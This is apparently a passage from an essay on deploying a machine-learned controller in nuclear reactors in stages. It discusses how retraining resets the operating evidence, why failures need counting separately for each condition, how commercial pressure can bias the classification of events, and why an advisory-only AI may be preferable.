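Evidence loses some or all of its value when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessors are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The method assumes the car's software stays the same. It also fits staged deployment poorly, because it relies on the new conditions probably being no worse, and each new stage usually brings harder ones.

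### Objections to staged deployment

#### Every update may reset the evidence

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. If an owner retrains a controller at every refuelling, 18 months apart, one reactor would collect about 13,000 hours between updates and never reach the 30,000 needed for the 0.0001 target. Ten reactors would together collect about 131,000 hours, enough for that target but less than half of what the 0.00001 target requires.

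Salako and colleagues consider the rule too strict because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. They would instead estimate the probability that a new version is no worse than the old one, partly from how often past changes did harm. This seems sensible for ordinary software corrections. Retraining has a poorer record so far, since large misses came back when Lee and colleagues retrained their model for a second rod arrangement. If 3 of an owner's last 20 retrained models were worse than the ones they replaced, the owner could hardly claim more than 85 per cent confidence that the next would be no worse.

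The simplest approach is to freeze the model while collecting evidence. Change control then requires a recorded reason for each update, tests chosen beforehand and approval before installation. A new version can run in shadow mode while the old one stays in control, but evidence from closed-loop operation has to be collected again for the new version. The supervisory limit also needs to be reassessed because, as Bishop and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the system it monitors.

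A frozen model can't adapt as the plant changes. Developers can reduce this problem by training and testing one version in advance for the whole fuel cycle. If no single version can handle the whole cycle, the owner has good reason not to use that controller.

#### Success in one condition proves little about the next

Suppose the controller runs for 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, but the plant changes power in only 2 per cent of them. Those 600 hours support a claim of no more than 0.005 dangerous commands per hour of changing power, which is fifty times the advertised rate. At the sixth stage the plant might change power for a quarter of the time, and the owner would be relying on the part of the record with the least evidence.

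The remedy is to count hours separately for each condition. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes something similar for machine-learning components, with a separate failure probability for each situation. Separate counts reveal the shortage of evidence, but they also lengthen the programme considerably. A plant will never accumulate enough hours in conditions it rarely meets, so the owner has to rely on simulated faults for those conditions, or hand control to a conventional controller when they arise.

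#### Commercial pressure

The conditions for advancing only help if the owner keeps to them. Waiting 3.4 years is expensive, so an owner may be tempted to reclassify an event that counts against the AI. One dangerous command in 30,000 hours raises the upper limit on the rate from 0.0001 to about 0.00016 an hour, unless the owner blames a faulty sensor and does not count it. Bishop and colleagues already see intense pressure to authorise self-driving cars, which have attracted huge investment and political interest.

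Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that companies will deploy before they have enough accident data. They would require less confidence at the start in exchange for strict monitoring in service and a strong safety culture. This is realistic, but the company benefits first, and its incentive to keep monitoring may weaken once the product earns money.

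Owners can guard against this by defining dangerous commands and setting the conditions before each stage begins. Someone whose budget and career don't depend on the outcome should classify the events and decide whether to advance. MIT's licence similarly requires a safeguards committee to approve each new controller. Stepping back should require less agreement than advancing, so that one shift supervisor can return the reactor to conventional control without proving that the learned controller is at fault.

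### Stopping at advice

An owner could also stop at the fourth stage and never connect the AI to the rods. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators, plant owners and technologists considered AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. Participants favoured keeping such a system strictly within the conditions it was trained on. For high-stakes decisions, they suggested checking its output against fixed rules or physics models, or using it only as a second opinion alongside conventional methods. They saw considerable value in the technology but thought it was still difficult to justify technically.

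An AI that only advises operators avoids the hardest part of validation, because a wrong output has no effect on the reactor until a person acts on it. Validation still has to cover how crews use the advice. The risks the IAEA lists include over-reliance, loss of expertise, and under-reliance, which makes the tool useless.

For today's large plants, AI that advises operators seems a better choice than AI that controls the reactor directly. These plants need operators anyway, and their conventional controllers already hold power steady, so closed-loop AI would have to offer a substantial benefit to justify years of testing. An advisory system can provide some of that benefit, for example by suggesting a better schedule of boron changes for the night.

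A remote microreactor with no crew has nobody on site for an AI to advise. Grosvenor and colleagues propose an intermediate arrangement for such reactors, based on GURU's division of authority between learned models and validated physics. The learned layer only suggests corrections to the control drums (rotating absorbers that serve the same purpose as control rods), and a person supervises remotely and can shut the reactor down. But a conventional controller might run the reactor well enough without a learned layer, and the owner should test that first.
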